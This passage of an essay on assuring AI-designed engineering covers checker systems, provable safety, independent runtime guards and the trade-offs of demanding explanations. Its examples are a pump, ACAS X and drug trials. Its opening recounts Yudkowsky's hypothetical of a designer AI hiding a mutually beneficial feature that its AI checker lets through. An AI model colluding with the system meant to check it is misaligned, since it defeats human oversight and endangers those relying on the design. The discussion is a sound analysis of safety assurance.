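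Yudkowsky adds a worse possibility, that sufficiently intelligent systems might cooperate against the people who set one to check the other. In his example, a system designing tiny machines hides something in the design that would benefit both itself and the checker, and the checker lets it through. The example assumes abilities well beyond those shown in any of the nine cases, and two systems can agree on a wrong answer without conspiring. But a record of one system approving the other's work would look the same whether or not they were conspiring.

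Asking the designer for a rationale helps only if people test that rationale. Tan cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Tan also cites reviews showing that both experts and beginners become complacent about automation, and that training alone does not prevent this. An engineer's signature therefore shows who took responsibility for a design, but not that the design is right.

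### Proofs about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and a large group of co-authors including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes demanding something stronger than tests. The scheme has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

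The pump shows how this could work. Let the specification be that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. The world model says that the pressure can rise by at most 0.5 bar per second, and that the pump takes one second to stop. A controller checks the pressure every 0.2 seconds and cuts the power at 9.4 bar. In the worst case, the pressure is just under 9.4 at one check, and keeps rising for the 0.2 seconds until the next and for the second after that. It therefore reaches at most

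9.4 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 1) = 10 bar

The proof holds for every sequence of readings and every decision the firmware makes, so it covers far more than 3,000 hours of tests. But if a worker suddenly closes a valve downstream and the pressure rises by 2 bar per second, it could reach 9.4 + 2 × 1.2 = 11.8 bar. The pipe may then burst even though the arithmetic in the proof was correct.

Critics concentrate on the gap between proofs and the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs are about symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would need models far more accurate than anyone has. The proofs about ACAS X had this limit because they assumed that pilots follow instructions.

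Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty, that cautious bounds are often good enough, and that people can review a stated assumption about valves more easily than the inside of a neural network. This seems right for pumps, adders and lifts. But nobody has an adequate model of how a new chemical affects every organism exposed to it, or of how millions of people will respond to a piece of software, and Yudkowsky's argument is most worrying for designs like these.

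### Simple guards around complicated parts

The pressure cut-off does not depend on how the firmware works, so engineers can move it from the firmware to a small separate device that can switch off the pump. The AI-written controller is then unrestricted below 9.4 bar. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2025), two specialists in safety-critical systems, favour this kind of arrangement. As Tan summarizes their position, where engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, such as one based on machine learning, the architecture should compensate, for example with a strongly assured guard that checks the component while it runs, or with a backup of a different design.

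A guard also reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose 3,000 clean hours show that the firmware causes dangerous pressure less than once in 1,000 hours, and 3,000 clean trials show that the guard fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, the pressure passes the limit less than once in a million hours. Testing the whole system would take 3 million hours to show this.

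The main weakness is that the guard may not be independent of the device it checks. If both read the same pressure sensor and it sticks, neither will act. The guard should have its own sensor, and people or conventional tools should write its few lines of code, since an AI system that wrote the code for both could make the same mistake twice. Yudkowsky's worry about checkers that bargain with designers doesn't apply, because the guard only compares one number with another and can't bargain.

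A guard protects only against hazards that somebody anticipated. This one does nothing if the firmware runs the pump too slowly or wears out its bearings. A guard also needs a safe state to fall back on. Stopping a pump is safe in a garden, but it could be the worst response in a cooling system, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

The bracket could have a guard too, such as a second strap that would carry the pipe if the bracket broke. The strap and the bracket could not conspire, but engineers would have to make sure that the same corrosion wouldn't destroy both.

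For emissions, the equivalent guard would have been an independent instrument that measured exhaust on the road, the quantity that regulators wanted to limit.

### What demanding an explanation can cost

All of these proposals allow the main component to remain unexplained, and there are good reasons to allow it. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not show how it relieves pain until 1971. Keeping it off the market until then would have protected nobody. The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, evidence that an AI system is accurate can matter more than its ability to explain its results.

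Relying on an explanation can also be fatal if the explanation is wrong. After a heart attack, patients with irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. That reasoning would have satisfied people who insisted on a rationale, and only the count of deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that it was wrong. In the trial, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

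The engineering cases include a similar trade-off. In simulation, out of every 1,000 encounters that would have become near collisions, about 36 still did under the readable rules of TCAS and about 15 under the ACAS X table. By these figures, rejecting the table because nobody can give a short reason for each entry would mean accepting about 21 more near collisions per 1,000 such encounters in order to keep rules people can explain. An undiscovered flaw in the table would have to cause more than that many to reverse the result, which would mean the simulations were badly wrong.

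This argument works best for errors that occur at random, as the effects of a drug mostly do. A drug cannot detect a trial and behave better during it, and doctors keep counting deaths after it goes on sale. But a flaw in a shared table or program is in every copy. If a particular situation triggers the flaw, or someone who knows about it creates that situation on purpose, the copies can fail together. An average over 1,000 ordinary encounters does not show how bad that would be.
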